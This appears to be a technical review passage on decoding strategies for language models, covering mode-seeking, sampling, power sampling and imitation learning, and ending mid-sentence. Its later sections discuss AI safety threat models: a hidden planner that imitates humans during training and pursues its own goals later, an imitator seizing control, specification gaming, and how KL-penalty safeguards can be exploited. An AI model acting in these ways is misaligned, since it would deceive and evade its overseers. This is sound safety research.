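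The variety of possible answers also explains why factual questions fared better than open-ended ones. LLaMA-7B's mode for the name of Google's email service was "Gmail". There are few ways to give that answer, so one of them can be more probable than an empty response. A long answer can also be more probable than an empty one if its wording is fixed. When Alpaca was asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, its mode was 151 tokens from the preamble, but when it was asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, its mode was empty.

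Blocking empty outputs did not solve the problem for LLaMA-7B. When *Making the Most of your Model* repeated the search with this restriction, 17.2% of the modes were a command that closes a block of code in the typesetting language LaTeX. One could block that command too, but it is sometimes the right answer, and many other strings may need blocking. A rule against repeating the prompt would also exclude some right answers, since a proofreader has to repeat most of a text.

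A mode can also be well formed and false. When asked for the first British instrumental to top the US charts, Alpaca assigned 15% probability to a single complete sentence naming "Apache" by the Shadows. The correct answer is "Telstar" by the Tornados. Removing degenerate outputs does not correct such errors.

### Searching under a condition

The remedy that Yoshida and colleagues propose is to search for the most probable output among those with a chosen property:

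y* = argmax P(y | x, A(y) = a)

Here A(y) is some property of the output, such as its length, and a is the value it should have. The result is a conditional mode, the most probable output for which A(y) = a. Each repair may uncover another fault, as happened with LLaMA-7B. For example, the most probable text of twelve tokens could be one word repeated twelve times.

For the translation and story models, this mostly did not happen. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens. Searching for longer outputs was too slow, because long texts have low probabilities, so the search can rule out few beginnings early. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's mode was empty. Its most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", which was about one-fifth as probable as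 the empty output. In one story about a girl and her telescope, the most probable seven-token ending matched the human-written ending word for word.

They also published randomly chosen examples. All 30 of the conditional story endings were grammatical and relevant. For ten source sentences with empty modes, eight of the 12-token translations were grammatical. Some translations were fluent but wrong, such as "Leave it to me to trust my parents" for a sentence that means "Leave your parents to me". For a sentence about a company that might sell a steelworks, the ten-token mode was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", a diplomatic title and probably another stock phrase from the training data. Their description of these modes as "almost universally high quality" is therefore a little generous for translation.

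For longer texts they used a modified beam search. Let a stand for the finished text having the desired property. Bayes' rule then gives the score of a partial text:

log P(y₁…yₜ | x, a) = log P(y₁…yₜ | x) + log P(a | x, y₁…yₜ) − log P(a | x)

The first term on the right is the ordinary beam search score. The second is the chance that a text with this beginning will end up with the property. A separate classifier, trained on the model's own outputs, estimates this chance. The third term is the same for every candidate, so the search leaves it out.

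A simpler alternative to this guided search forbids the end token until the text reaches the desired length and then forces it, often in mid-sentence. With a beam of five and the length of the human translation as the target, guided search found the more probable translation for 62.5% of the sentences and the simpler method for 26.4%. Guided search also scored higher on BLEURT, a learned measure of closeness in meaning to a human translation (63.9 against 59.9), while the BLEU scores were almost equal. A working system would have to predict the length of the human translation.

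LLaMA-7B needed a broader condition than length. Yoshida and colleagues labeled 14,000 of its outputs as good or bad using a reward model, which scores answers roughly as people would. They trained the classifier on these labels and tested guided beam search on 248 new instructions.

| Judge | Preferred guided search | Tie | Preferred ordinary beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 55.0% | 14.6% | 30.5% |
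| GPT-4 | 56.9% | 16.9% | 26.2% |
| The reward model | 64.9% | 17.0% | 18.1% |

The reward model had labelled the training examples, so its scores are not independent evidence that the repair helps. The human result is better evidence, but it does not show that the mode is good once degenerate outputs are removed, because the reward model rates overall quality and the classifier therefore also steered the search towards answers that people like. The classifier did little to prevent repetition, and one answer repeatedly stated how old Bruce Lee would be if he were alive. Another denied that long walks are good for one's health, although ordinary beam search had correctly said that they are. The experiment also did not compare these answers with sampled ones, so it shows an improvement on ordinary beam search but not whether sampling would have done better still.

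### Model error as a rival cause

Noise in the data cannot account for every empty mode. The story data were much cleaner than the translation data, and Yoshida and colleagues attribute the story model's empty modes to model error. They suspect that the extra training did not fully replace what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where a text ends.

The translation model's developers also added noise through label smoothing, a training method that in this case spread a tenth of the target probability at each step evenly over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this alone would teach a model to assign a probability of 2 in a million to ending a translation immediately. That is far below the actual figure of about 1 in 10,000, but it would still make an empty translation more probable than any translation with a surprisal of more than 19 bits.

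Ott and colleagues found another error in translation models, which spread probability too thinly. In their experiment with added copies, when copies were rare in the training data, the model produced too few exact copies but also produced partial copies, which the data did not contain. Together, the exact and partial copies matched the amount of copying in the data. The model had learned how often to copy but had spread that probability over similar texts.

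Contamination does more harm when a model spreads probability too thinly. If the model divides the probability of each good answer among 32 texts, each text's surprisal rises by five bits, and a blank answer can become the mode with 1/32 as much contamination. Better training could remove those five bits. But if an answer has 40 bits of surprisal because good answers really do vary that much, better training could not make it more probable than a blank that occurs once in a million examples, which has a surprisal of about 20 bits.

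Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021), in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, tried to find the stage at which the right modes disappear. They took the k most probable texts under the true distribution and counted how far down a later distribution's ranking one must go to find them all:

O_k(p‖q) = the smallest k′ for which the top k′ texts of q include the top k texts of p

Here p is the earlier distribution and q is the later one. If the trained model ranks one of the true top ten 4,000th and the other nine higher, the cost is 4,000.

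This calculation needs a complete ranking, so the researchers invented tiny languages with seven tokens and texts of at most ten tokens, which allow about 12 million texts. In one language, a neural network with random settings determined the probabilities, so the texts had regular patterns. In another, each text had a random probability of its own. A third combined the two to imitate real data with regular patterns and some exceptions.

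Mode loss was most severe for the combined language. The true modes already ranked poorly in a sample of 500,000 texts, and they ranked even lower in the model trained on that sample. Beam search and ancestral sampling then missed many of the trained model's own modes. Ancestral sampling missed more than beam search, as expected, because it does not search for modes.

These results show that the mode can change at every stage, but the languages are too small and artificial to show which stage matters most for a real model. Kulikov and colleagues also count a model as successful when it recovers the true modes, exceptions included. If the contamination argument is right, that is the wrong goal for noisy data, because the true mode may be a blank, and a model that recovers it has learned its data correctly.

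A conditional search can exclude a blank output regardless of its cause, so it is useful even when no one knows how much of the problem comes from the data and how much from the model.

### The code reviewer after the repair

The repair works less well for the code reviewer. In the first version of that example, "Looks fine." was the mode at 10%, although the expert names the flaw in 60% of reviews. Blocking those two words leaves 45 wordings at 2% each, of which 30 are warnings and 15 are long approvals. All of them tie for the mode, so which one appears depends on something arbitrary, such as the search order. If one approval had 2.1%, the search would return it every time, although warnings would still make up about 60% of reviews. In the second version, 90 wordings tie at 1% each, and the output again does not show that the share of warnings is now 25%.

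This expert does give "Looks fine." as a real verdict in one review out of ten, whereas a blank is never a correct translation of a sentence. Blocking "Looks fine." raises the share of warnings among the remaining reviews from 60% to 67% in the first version, and from 25% to 28% in the second. *Making the Most of your Model* mentions a similar difficulty with chatbots that decline requests with fixed wording. Such a refusal could be the mode even if the model gave refusing a probability of only 1%, but blocking all refusals would remove the justified ones too.

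Choosing an output's length can also change its conclusion. In one story Yoshida and colleagues tested, a woman who dislikes high heels wears flat shoes and her friends admire them. The most probable eight-token ending was "Francine never wore heels again," while the most probable ten-token ending was "Francine decided to wear heels more often." If warnings and approvals tend to differ in length, a developer who sets a review's length may also be choosing its conclusion.

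Searching only among warnings does not show how likely the expert is to give one, since the search returns a warning even if the expert would write one only once in a thousand reviews. Guided beam search leaves out this probability, P(a | x), where a means that the review names the flaw. It is 60% in the first version and 25% in the second. It can be calculated by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that give a warning, or estimated from samples.

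## The case for seeking the most probable output

Blocking blank answers is worthwhile only if the most probable of the remaining answers tends to be good. The main reason to expect this is that wrong answers vary more than correct ones. Suppose 40% of experts get a calculation right, and the other 60% reach thirty different wrong results, each reached by 2% of the experts. A model that has learned these experts perfectly gives the right result a probability of 40%. Sampling from the model gives the right result 40% of the time, the same as picking an expert at random. Choosing the most probable answer gives the right result every time, even though most of the experts were wrong.

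### Chess players below a rating cap

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on chess. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of games from Lichess, a free chess website. The models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training text contained moves and results, but no ratings, board positions or rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strength levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

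At a temperature of 0.001, where decoding is almost greedy, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. They outperformed their training data only at low temperatures. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The theory behind the result treats the model as an average of the experts. If expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x), a model that learns from k experts equally has the distribution

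f(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

Ancestral sampling from this average gets the average of the experts' scores, so it can never beat the best expert, but choosing the most probable answer can. If each expert always gives the same answer to x, f(y | x) is the share of experts who give y, and the most probable answer is the one that would win a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats every expert if and only if choosing the most probable answer does.

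A move can win such a vote without a majority. One proof covers experts who each master a different kind of position and guess at random elsewhere. With five such experts and ten possible moves, the right move has a probability of 28% in every position, and each wrong move has 8%. If the five kinds of position are equally common, each expert plays the right move 28% of the time, as does a model that samples its moves, while a model that always picks the most probable move is right every time.

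The improvement in the chess games came mostly from a few positions. For the model with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

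Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. In common positions, players rated up to 1000 chose the most varied moves, and those rated up to 1500 chose the least varied. A 1000-rated player may therefore resemble a 1500-rated player with random errors added, while a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. Three models are too few to establish this explanation, since the players' skill changed along with the variety of their moves.

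Chess suits the argument because each move has one standard notation, so its probability isn't split among paraphrases. The models also chose one move at a time in reply to an opponent, rather than searching for the most probable complete game. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' scores on a reading test, but those answers were short too.

### When experts share an error

A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and held an independent, random false belief about each of the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on the writing of 100 experts completed over 80% of the facts correctly with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' own.

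Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions, so their errors don't cancel out. They argue that a model can still outperform its sources if people write more about what they know. Informed statements then appear more often in the training data, so the most common statement is more likely to be true.

When many experts make the same error, that error can become the most probable output. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compares random errors with errors that follow one consistent false system. The model preferred the false system in 72% of paired comparisons when it made up 60% of the data, and in 90% when it made up 80%. If a model assigns 60% probability to a false answer and 40% to the true one, sampling produces the true answer four times in ten, while choosing the most probable answer always produces the false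 one.

Language models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

A vote can also discard knowledge that only a minority has. A low temperature makes a model less likely to repeat a blunder that a quarter of chess players make, but also less likely to warn of a flaw in a program that a quarter of reviewers notice.

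### Committing to one of two good actions

One argument for seeking the most probable output comes from robotics and applies when there is more than one good answer. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. A model that fits a single bell curve to the driver's steering centres the curve between left and right, and so drives into the obstacle.

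They trace the crash to the measure of closeness that training minimises. The KL divergence from the expert's distribution p to the model's distribution q is a sum over all actions a:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The forward KL divergence from expert to model is infinite if the model never takes an action that the expert sometimes takes, so minimizing it pushes the model to cover everything the expert does. The reverse KL divergence is infinite if the model ever takes an action that the expert never would. In a toy problem, the expert picks two good actions equally often, but the model must either always take one of them or follow a mixed policy that sometimes takes a bad third action. Minimizing forward KL selects the mixed policy even if it takes the bad action 80% of the time. Minimizing reverse KL selects a policy that always takes the same good action, a way of failing that Ke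 and colleagues call "predictable and safe".

Sampling avoids the crash as well. The crash comes from predicting a single bell curve, whereas a language model gives every token its own probability. It can put 50% on "left", 50% on "right" and nothing on "straight ahead", so a sample is always one of the two good actions. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, likewise attribute averaging to models that predict a single value or a single bell curve, and study robot policies that sample from several distinct strategies instead. They also found that standard simulated tasks seldom offer several distinct good actions, so policies that always predict one action remain competitive there. However, *MARS Policy* (2026) notes that such policies can hit obstacles through averaging.

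Committing to one strategy helps when a robot makes many decisions in a row. According to *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026), policies that use sampling often suffer from "mode bouncing", or switching between strategies. A car that samples "left" and then "right" a moment later may still hit the obstacle it is trying to avoid. Language models are less prone to this because they condition each token on everything they have already written.

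### Greedy decoding against sampling on benchmarks

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for mode-seeking in language models. It compares the score from greedy decoding with the average score of 16 to 128 runs sampled at a temperature of 1. The table shows the scores of two of the paper's seven main models and lists the exceptions among all seven.

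| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo, greedy / sampled | Llama-3-8B, greedy / sampled | Sampling scored higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | all except Mistral-7B |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | Mistral-7B |
| MixEval (mixed questions with set answers) | 89.2 / 88.8 | 74.6 / 72.5 | Mistral-7B |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | Llama-3-8B |
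| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | none |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | none |

Greedy decoding scored higher in 32 of the 42 comparisons, sampling scored higher in nine, and one was a tie. With Mistral-7B, sampling won only twice, by 0.1 and 0.2 points. Greedy decoding's lead was largest in programming, where one wrong token can break a program.

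Song and colleagues suggest that sampling did better on AlpacaEval because its requests are simpler and more open-ended. But Arena-Hard is open-ended too, and more than half of its requests concern programming. On WildBench, a set of real users' requests, greedy decoding and sampling scored within 0.2 points of each other on creative tasks for two of the three models tested. On programming tasks, greedy decoding scored higher for all three.

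These results do not show that greedy decoding beats sampling in general. The sampled runs used the full distribution, including the rare tokens that nucleus sampling would exclude, so some of greedy decoding's advantage may come from avoiding those tokens. The models also date from 2023 and 2024 and had all been post-trained. Greedy decoding often misses the mode, so its success is weak evidence about how well exact search would work.

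### Sharpening whole answers

Between sampling and exact search lies a rule that favors probable answers without always returning the top one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescale:

P_α(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

The sum runs over all possible answers y′. Setting α = 1 gives ancestral sampling, and as α grows without limit, sampling approaches choosing the mode.

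Lowering the temperature is a different operation, because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, an answer can begin with A or B. A leads to one answer, with a probability of 44%, and B leads to two answers, with a probability of 28% each. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives 0.194 for A and 2 × 0.0784 = 0.157 for B, so an answer starts with A 55% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 0.44 and 0.56, so an answer starts with A only 38% of the time. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that lowering the temperature reweights next tokens without information about the answers they lead to. Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning, where a step can look probable but lead only to improbable solutions.

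Nobody can compute the sum over all answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their algorithm writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there, and decides whether to keep the new version. The chance of keeping it is

min{1, [P(new)^α × Q(old | new)] / [P(old)^α × Q(new | old)]}

where Q is the probability of proposing one version given the other. With ten such attempts per block, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

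With α = 4, the method improved on ordinary sampling for all three models they tested. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent correct, were:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

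In eight of the nine combinations of model and test, low temperature alone provided more than 60% of the gain. Power sampling also raised all three models' scores on AlpacaEval, so its benefits weren't limited to questions with one right answer.

Later tests support a smaller benefit. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduces a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and does as well or better in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran the original algorithm on three other models. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the algorithm did not meaningfully outperform greedy decoding. It also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

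In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that the algorithms reach their target distribution. A much simpler procedure generated 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept and copied the four most probable. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for the method from *Power-SMC*.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution more faithfully. Without instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short answers. The instruction-tuned version scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% at low temperature. The researchers conclude that the earlier algorithms avoided short answers because they failed to reach their target, much as beam search in translation avoided empty outputs by missing the mode.

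### One form or few

The defence of mode-seeking depends on the right answer having only one form, or a few. Suppose the right answers have a total probability of q, spread evenly over n wordings, and the most probable wrong text has a probability of w. The mode is then right only if

q / n > w

A chess move or a number has few possible wordings, so n is close to one. In the first version of the code-review example, the warnings have a total probability of q = 60%, split evenly among n = 30 wordings. Each wording therefore has a probability of 2%, while "Looks fine." has 10%. A warning would be the most probable output only if the 60% were split among five wordings or fewer.

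Raising the probabilities of complete reviews to a power makes this worse:

| Kind of review, first version | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that names the flaw | 60% | 43% | 4% |
| Long approval | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| "Looks fine." | 10% | 36% | 93% |

"Looks fine." is five times as probable as any other single review. Squaring the probabilities makes it 25 times as probable, and raising them to the fourth power makes it 625 times as probable.

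The same temperature can strengthen or suppress a verdict, depending on how the expert's reviews begin. Suppose all warnings start with one word, all long approvals with another, and "Looks fine." with a third. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of these first words change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%. If every review starts with a different word instead, "Looks fine." rises from 10% to 36%, as it does under squaring.

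Reasoning problems can fail the condition too, because several solutions may lead to the right answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, sampled eight solutions per problem and took the most common final answer. Replacing ordinary samples with power samples lowered scores in seven of nine model-test combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In a typical failure, three moderately probable solutions lead to the right answer, and one wrong solution is more probable than any of them. Sharpening favors the wrong solution even though the right answer had more total probability. Yang and colleagues also found that the same exponent barely changes the distribution for some problems and nearly collapses it for others.

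Greedy decoding can fail in the same way at a single step, as in the loops Pipis and colleagues studied. On one of their artificial search tasks, accuracy was 15.0% with greedy decoding and 79.8% at temperature 1.

A developer can sometimes meet the condition by asking for a verdict in a fixed form, such as "flaw" or "no flaw", before any explanation. In the first version of the code-review example, "flaw" is then the most probable verdict at 60%, and squaring the probabilities raises it to 69%. In the second version, where the expert names the flaw in one review out of four, squaring lowers "flaw" from 25% to 10%, and taking the fourth power lowers it to about 1%.

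## The case for sampling from the expert's distribution

Ancestral sampling from a perfect model produces each kind of answer as often as the expert does, whereas sharpening and mode-seeking change those frequencies. This matters for arguments that it is safe to build AI systems that imitate humans, because those arguments are about how likely a system is to do something and so depend on its whole distribution of behaviour.

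### Safety through indistinguishability

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced AI system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be easy to tell from a human on both counts. Imitators are trained to be indistinguishable from humans, so anyone who predicts such a catastrophe has to explain in detail how the training would fail.

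Cohen and Hutter also reply to six arguments for the opposite view. One is that the network might contain a hidden planner that imitates humans well during training, so that training doesn't change it, and pursues its own goals later. They answer that during training the planner's only useful function would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network predicts humans. A constant signal could do this equally well, so training would keep changing the planner or replace it. Another argument is that a model continuing a story about a superintelligent AI might carry out the AI's plan. They reply that the model would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world and so couldn't write a plan that works.

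This case for safety requires the system's behaviour, as well as its predictions, to resemble a human's. As the code-review example showed, a system that returns the mode fails this requirement even if its model is perfect. That doesn't make the system likely to seize power, but the argument from indistinguishability no longer applies to it.

The argument has a weakness under any decoding rule. Nobody has ever been in a position to take total control, so no training data show what people would do in that position. Many copies of an imitation, each running much faster than a person, might come closer to it than any human has.

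### Objections to imitating humans

The online post *Just Imitate Humans?* asks whether many fast imitations of humans could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Commenters raised several objections.

One concerns planning. Human decisions come from planning, so a good imitator has to learn something like a planner. Krueger had warned in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that it might learn superhuman planning instead of human planning, because superhuman planning may be simpler to describe without human shortcuts and limits. The post's author replied that a Bayesian predictor would immediately drop this hypothesis, because people in the data don't behave like superhuman planners. Krueger called this a very good argument but pointed out that neural networks may learn differently. A network might learn planning in general first and human limits only later, with a dangerous period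 in between. Sampling would not prevent this, because the fault would be in the model's distribution.

Another commenter objected that an imitation accurate enough to be safe may need more data and computing power than an AI that simply pursues a goal, so somebody could build the dangerous system first. The author answered that an AI able to take over the world would also need an accurate model of people. The commenter doubted this, because killing everyone might not require understanding them in such detail.

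Commenters also worried that humans are unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that an imitator would waste effort modelling people's quirks and errors. Both concerns apply fully to sampling, because it reproduces bad behaviour and quirks as often as the model predicts them.

The post suggested finding the single most probable model of the humans, given the data, and freezing it, rather than keeping the whole range of possible models. This is also a kind of mode-seeking, but over models of the expert instead of answers.

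### Sampling answers and sampling models

Posterior sampling can mean drawing an answer from one model's distribution, given the question. It can also mean keeping many models of the expert, each weighted by the evidence, and drawing one of them before drawing an answer from it. The second procedure gives an answer y to a question x with probability

P(y | x, data) = Σ w(π | data) × π(y | x)

where π is a model of the expert and w(π | data) is its probability given the data.

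Suppose the evidence supports two models of a reviewer. The first has 60% probability and predicts a warning about a change 25% of the time, while the second has 40% probability and predicts one 90% of the time. Sampling only from the more probable model produces a warning 25% of the time. Choosing a model at random according to these probabilities, then sampling from it, produces a warning 51% of the time (0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 90%). Sampling answers from only one model leaves out the uncertainty about which model is right.

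A system that draws a new model for every sentence may write one sentence as a reviewer who has run the program and the next as a reviewer who hasn't. Keeping the same model for a whole review avoids this.

Sampling an answer from a single model is easy, because the model generates it one token at a time. It gets harder when the answer has to meet a condition that depends on the whole text, such as passing a set of tests. One can draw complete answers and throw away the failures, but if one answer in a thousand passes, getting a passing answer takes a thousand draws on average.

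Sequential Monte Carlo methods save work by dropping unpromising answers early. They start with several partial answers, called particles, and extend each one by a random token or block of tokens. Each particle has a weight, which rises or falls as the particle becomes more or less likely to meet the condition. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the method draws a new set from the old one, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. It then resets the weights to be equal and continues. As the number of particles grows, the finished answers approach a true sample from the model's distribution under the condition.

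Sequential Monte Carlo resembles beam search, but it selects partial answers at random, in proportion to their weights. If two partial answers have weights of 75% and 25% and there is room for one, beam search always keeps the first, while sequential Monte Carlo keeps the second a quarter of the time. With too few particles, however, repeated copying can leave every finished answer with the same beginning.

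### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that keeps many models of the expert and asks the expert when the models disagree. It learns while it works, in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory assumed that the learner could start over after a mistake, which a self-driving car can't do after a crash.

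The imitator starts with a list of possible models and a prior weight for each. Whenever the expert acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. It ignores its own actions because they are not evidence about the expert.

Next, it ranks the models by weight and selects a top set. The n-th model on the list belongs to the set if

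w(πₙ) ≥ α × [w(π₁) + w(π₂) + … + w(πₙ)]

where w is now the updated weight and α is a small number that the designer chooses. A smaller α lets in more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

For each possible action a, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

p(a) = min π(a | history), over all π in the top set

These minimums, p(a), add up to less than one if the models disagree. The imitator takes action a with probability p(a), and it asks the expert to act instead with the leftover probability, θ = 1 − Σ p(a).

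An invented example with three models of a reviewer shows the effect of α.

| Model | Weight | Warns | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | 75% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 10% |

With α = 0.2, the top set contains A and B but not C, whose weight is below 20%. The imitator warns with probability 25%, approves with probability 60%, and asks the expert with the remaining 15%. With α = 0.05, C joins the set, so the probability of approving falls to 10% and the probability of asking rises to 65%.

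As long as the true model of the expert is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert would. When we include the times the imitator asks the expert, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the expert's own, so an action the expert would never take has zero probability.

### What the imitator guarantees

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the top set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also limit how often the imitator asks for help. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

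E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The sum runs over all future steps, so it can be finite only if the probability of asking tends to zero, though the imitator may never stop asking completely.

Their last result concerns bad events. Let p be the probability that some event would happen within t steps if the expert did everything. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true model stays in the top set, is at most

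c / [ln r − 3 ln ln(1 + ∛r)]³, where c = t²s and r = c/(27p)

This bound approaches zero as p does, whatever the event is and however bad it would be, so nobody has to list the dangers in advance. The result requires that the world respond to an action in the same way whether the expert or the imitator chose it.

The bound falls very slowly as p shrinks, because it depends on p only through a logarithm. In the travel-agency test below, it drops under 100% only if p is smaller than about 10 to the power of −2.7 × 10¹⁹. The bound on asking is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in the same test, which had only 32,768 steps. These proofs therefore show that safe imitation is possible in principle but give no useful numbers for a practical system.

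All the results also assume that the true expert is one of the models on the list. Cohen and colleagues say that this is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They give no general advice on choosing α, because a good choice depends on the true model's prior weight, which is unknown.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency. An employee finds restaurants for three fussy clients, deciding each time whether the restaurant should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a setting that looks good on Instagram. The employee chooses each feature for each client with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, since many clients want variety from night to night. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the employee. A client quits if some other set of four probabilities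 explains the recommendations more than 100 times as well as the client's own.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. About 12,300 of the steps called for a recommendation, so the employee had to make roughly 4% of the recommendations.

Always choosing the most likely recommendation would lose clients quickly. If a client wants a Michelin-starred restaurant two nights in three, the most likely choice is a starred restaurant every night. After n nights, this record has probability (2/3)ⁿ under the client's real wishes and 1 under the hypothesis that the client always wants a star, so it is 1.5ⁿ times as likely under the second. At n = 12 the ratio is about 130, and the client quits. A client with two such preferences quits after six recommendations.

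Of the 81 possible clients, 65 have at least one feature with a probability of 2/3 and would leave within twelve recommendations. The other 16 would stay, but only because no model in the simulation always outputs "no". A client who wants local specialties one night in three would never get them.

The employee might well have made any one of these recommendations, but would probably not have made a long run of them. Cohen and colleagues also show that the reverse KL divergence, from the imitator's behaviour to the expert's, grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average divergence per step goes to zero. For a system that always picks the most likely option, the divergence per step is the surprisal of that option, which stays the same however long the system runs.

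### Quantilizers

Sampling from the expert's distribution gives up the chance to do better than the expert. A quantilizer recovers some of that chance at a limited risk. Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by how useful they seem and picks one at random from the top share q of a base distribution, such as the top 10% (q = 0.1) of actions a human might take.

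Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property behind the guarantee. If D(a) is the probability of an action in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by any cost c(a) that is never negative, and adding up over all actions, gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D) / q

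If human reviewers approve a disastrous change once in 10,000 reviews, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 approves one at most once in 1,000. This holds even if its measure of usefulness is badly wrong. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the human.

A system that always returns the mode raises that answer's probability from D(a) to 1, so it can multiply the expected harm by as much as 1/D(a). That factor is 10 for "Looks fine." in the code-review example, and 400,000 for a blank answer that the model would give once in 400,000 draws.

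According to MIRI, quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the base distribution. With q = 0.1, a sequence of ten separate choices can become 10¹⁰ times as probable as in the base distribution.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, with mixed results. In one, the stated goal was to make a hopping robot lean forward, although the designer wanted it to move. A system that maximised the stated goal made the robot lean forward and fall over. Quantilizers did better on the true goal than the maximiser in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than it in the other two.

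The base distribution will usually be a learned imitation, and limiting the distance from an imitation is a weaker safeguard than limiting the distance from the person. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) conclude in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty on the KL divergence from a trusted model, is unreliable when that model is a Bayesian imitator. For example, an imitator may give a one-in-a-million probability to behaviour that the person would never show, because the data can't rule it out. A system can then show that behaviour every time with a KL divergence of only about 20 bits from the imitator.

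### Sampling where several models agree

Consensus sampling protects against a bad model among several. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer y from it, and computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y. It accepts y with probability

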